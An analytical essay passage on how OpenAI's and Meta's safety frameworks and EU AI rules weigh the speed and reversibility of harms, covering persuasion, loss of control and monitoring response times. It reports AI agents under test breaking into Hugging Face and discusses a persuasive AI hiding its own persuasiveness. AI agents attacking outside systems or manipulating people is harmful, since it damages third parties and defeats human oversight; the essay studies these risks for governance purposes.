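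Taken literally, the definition of "irremediable" covers harms that become inevitable once an outcome has occurred, because nobody can feasibly stop them. It doesn't require the harm to be permanent. If someone released a virus that spread for months, its victims' deaths might be inevitable from the first day, yet the surviving society could recover within a generation. OpenAI could call that harm irremediable while a longtermist called it recoverable. Neither OpenAI nor Meta specifies who must be unable to repair the harm, or within what period.

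The result also depends on when the analyst thinks the outcome begins. Kasirzadeh's collapse would count as instantaneous if the outcome were only the final blackout, but an analyst who included the preceding years of decline would have to prove that nobody could repair the damage.

In the second version of its framework, now called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta keeps the test but adds that some catastrophic harms may not meet all four conditions because they may, for example, "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It leaves these harms to its other safety processes. But by Meta's own definition, a harm fails the last condition only if it is both gradual and remediable, so unfolding gradually shouldn't be enough to exclude it.

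Meta nonetheless includes one harm that looks both gradual and partly repairable. Its list of cybersecurity outcomes covers large-scale fraud, including "pig butchering", in which criminals spend weeks or months winning a victim's trust before taking their money. Perhaps this qualifies because each victim feels the loss at once. By that standard, many harms that people call gradual would also qualify, including the Dutch tax authority's demands, since each family that received one felt the loss at once.

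Meta's treatment of loss of control, which it added in the second version, is more promising for gradual harms. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, contain or switch off AI systems and "cannot feasibly regain" that ability. It watches for the loss of people's ability to evaluate a model before deployment or monitor it in operation, rather than trying to predict every catastrophe that might follow. This approach can work even when the point of no return comes long before any visible damage, because it protects people's means of correcting mistakes.

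### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included persuasion as a tracked category. At the Critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest". In 2025 OpenAI dropped the category. It moved nuclear and radiological risks, but not persuasion, to its new "Research Categories", a list of possible severe risks that need more study.

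OpenAI explained that many of the problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said that it prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and supports laws on labelling AI-generated content, and that it would continue to study how persuasive its models are. It also said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, but did not specify which one. OpenAI's sentence about the criteria refers to its definition of severe harm, so persuasion may have failed on severity rather than reversibility.

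Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reached a different conclusion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The only technical ground he found for excluding persuasion was OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He partly defends the requirement, because he thinks there is good reason to leave out a harm that people can manage, even imperfectly, after it starts.

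Mowshowitz objects that persuaded people may not want anyone to undo the change, much as users in the trust trap have no reason to complain. An extremely persuasive AI could also convince them that it wasn't persuasive. He therefore thinks it doesn't matter that the harm is gradual and could in theory be repaired. He expects this problem to begin well below OpenAI's old Critical level.

This is a good objection to the word "feasible" in OpenAI's definition. A remedy that requires public support isn't feasible if the harm has destroyed that support. The objection doesn't show that AI can yet persuade people thoroughly enough to do that, and the evidence on chatbots and lasting beliefs is mixed. But OpenAI could have responded to that uncertainty by making persuasion a research category, which would have committed it to developing tests without requiring it to delay any product.

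Mowshowitz also criticises OpenAI for dropping "unknown unknowns", the first framework's category for dangers nobody had yet identified. OpenAI can still revise its list when a new danger becomes known. That works for harms people can repair, but there may be no clear evidence of an irreversible harm until it happens. Fortune (2025) reported that some AI safety and security experts welcomed the clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns about the changes.

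### Whether the companies have changed the test

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to update the framework to reflect what future models will be able to do and where they will operate. Two weeks later it was still applying the April 2025 version, which it linked to in *Path to Astra* when it announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't appear to have replaced the five conditions since that version.

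OpenAI has revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and is one of the documents that now deal with persuasion. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the October 2026 version says models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect this version. Unlike a tracked category, a rule of conduct against manipulation doesn't require anyone to measure how well a model could manipulate people if it broke the rule.

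OpenAI has called for shared thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards, according to a summary of its essay in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Like Meta's approach to loss of control, this would protect the ability to correct mistakes without requiring anyone to forecast each harm.

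Meta also seems to have kept its test. Its October 2026 assessment of the Muse Wonder models covered the framework's three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Outside those areas, Meta applies reversibility to individual actions, recommending that a person confirm before an AI agent does anything irreversible. This rule protects individual users and applies regardless of how many people the action affects.

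### Reversibility in EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for a list of high-risk uses of AI. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so it would cover a model like the one in the Dutch scandal. OpenAI's framework would not cover that harm. Even if all 43,000 recognised victims had lost €200,000 each, the total would be €8.6 billion, far below the framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

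Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to the list if they threaten health and safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the uses already there. The Commission must consider eleven factors, including how easily people can correct or reverse the system's outcome with the technical solutions available (Article 7(2)(i)). Under the same clause, the Commission may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, this rule covered only health and safety.

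The presumption helps people whose losses look minor or temporary to others. An official can't dismiss a wrongful benefits decision as easily reversible just because the state can return the money. But the presumption makes reversibility nearly useless for choosing between candidate uses. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or rights, so every eligible use involves harm that the Commission must treat as hard to reverse. It may still judge some of these harms harder to reverse than others, but the Act gives it no scale for comparing them.

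Other factors in Article 7 concern who bears a harm. The Commission must consider whether a system could affect one group disproportionately, whether people can realistically opt out of its decisions, and whether they have much less power than whoever uses it. The Act therefore treats the distribution of a harm separately from whether anyone can reverse it, and none of the eleven factors covers how quickly the harm occurs.

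Speed does appear in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, and its safety chapter covers the most capable of these. An appendix lists characteristics that contribute to a "systemic risk", including that the risk can materialise fast enough to outpace measures against it, and that it would cause lasting changes that are extremely difficult or impossible to reverse. Neither characteristic is required, so a developer can find that a slow, reversible risk is systemic.

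Developers who follow the Code must also assess four named risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes using AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations.

| Rule | Role of speed | Role of reversibility | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A sudden harm meets the last condition | A gradual harm must be irremediable | Not tracked |
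| Meta's framework | The same | The same, and a catastrophe must be potentially irreversible | Not among its three areas |
| AI Act, additions to the high-risk list | None stated | One of eleven factors, with a presumption against easy reversal | The Act bans some harmful techniques separately |
| Code of Practice | Contributes to a systemic risk | Contributes to a systemic risk | A named risk |

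OpenAI signed the Code, so it has to assess harmful manipulation, a risk that its own framework excludes. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation and explains how the company's practices fit the Code and a Californian law. Meta refused to sign the Code, although the AI Act still applies to it. A regulator that names manipulation as a risk can require developers to study it without first having to prove that its effects would be sudden or irremediable.

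### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

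METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August too. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI 'frontier'* (2026) gives a less precise figure of more than 1,000.

The break-in fell far short of OpenAI's severity threshold. Although companies can't take back copied information, they can also repair much of the damage from such an attack by closing security holes and rebuilding systems. Ranking harms by how hard they are to reverse would therefore put this one fairly low.

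Making sure it would not happen again still disrupted OpenAI's work. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. More than four weeks after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, a significant number of Astra runs were still paused. The Free Press Journal reports that the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for further safety and security work.

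OpenAI had selected the right risk, since it already tracked cybersecurity as a category, but its monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools.

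### Why speed can decide whether recovery is possible

OpenAI traced the attack to its agents nine days after it began and a week after it ended. That delay was tolerable because much of the harm could be repaired. If the agents had started something that nobody could stop after the third day, containing them on the ninth would have been too late.

The best argument for giving weight to speed is that a repair has to be finished in time:

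*time to detect the harm + time to decide + time to act < time until the point of no return*

A fast harm leaves less time for each stage. The table shows the chance of completing a response before the point of no return when the average delay is nine days or one day. It uses the invented assumption that a response is equally likely to be completed at any moment.

| Time until the point of no return | Average response of nine days | Average response of one day |
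|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11% | 63% |
| 3 days | 28% | 95% |
| 30 days | 96% | Nearly 100% |

With the slower response, a harm that becomes irreversible in a day is much more dangerous than one that takes a month, even if both would do equal damage. The table also shows that recoverability depends on how fast people respond. If a harm becomes irreversible in three days, people would probably fail to stop it with the slower response but would almost certainly stop it with the faster one.

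After the break-in, OpenAI tried to shorten its response time. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour is far shorter than nine days, but it doesn't include the time before the system detects anything. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

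The rule for uncertain cases may matter more than the half-hour limits, because it makes pausing the default. A pause is easy to reverse, but the harm it prevents may not be. If a pause costs $1 million and an unstoppable attack would cost $1 billion, pausing is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing the attack. The decision is also faster because nobody has to prove the attack is real.

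Detection can lag behind AI self-improvement. One of OpenAI's two signs that a model has reached the Critical level is that progress becomes five times faster for several months, so that improvements that used to take a whole model generation each take, for example, four weeks. Mowshowitz points out that at least three generations would pass before the company knew it had crossed the threshold, and probably four, since each new model could speed up work on the next. This sign is only a backup to the other, an AI agent that does research better than people. OpenAI would also act on that sign, which could give an earlier warning.

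Speed can make a harm worse in another way, because people need time to adapt. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. An economy that lost 1% of its jobs to automation each year for 40 years could in principle absorb the loss if employers didn't replace some of the people who retired. If it lost the same 40% in two years, employers would have to dismiss most of the people affected. The faster loss would do more harm, whether or not people eventually recovered.

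Gradual harms allow more time, but people may also take longer to respond to them. The signs may appear late, legislatures may argue for years, and institutions may take a decade to rebuild. Under the same assumptions, if a harm becomes irreversible after ten years and the average response takes fifteen, people have a 49% chance of responding in time. The chance is the same if the harm becomes irreversible in six days and the average response takes nine, because it depends on how quickly people respond relative to how quickly the harm becomes irreversible.

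If an estimate of recoverability already includes response times, then giving a sudden harm extra weight because it leaves less time to respond therefore counts the same disadvantage twice. But such estimates are difficult to make, and suddenness is much easier to recognize. This is the best justification for the word "instantaneous" in the OpenAI and Meta tests.

The shortcut, however, misses harms that unfold slowly but whose warning signs come too late. The Code of Practice comes closer to the underlying problem because it links speed to whether a risk can outpace the measures against it. OpenAI and Meta could go further by asking whether a harm would become irreversible before the responsible institutions were likely to detect it, decide what to do and act. That condition would cover both a three-day attack and a thirty-year loss of human influence that becomes visible only in the last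 five years.
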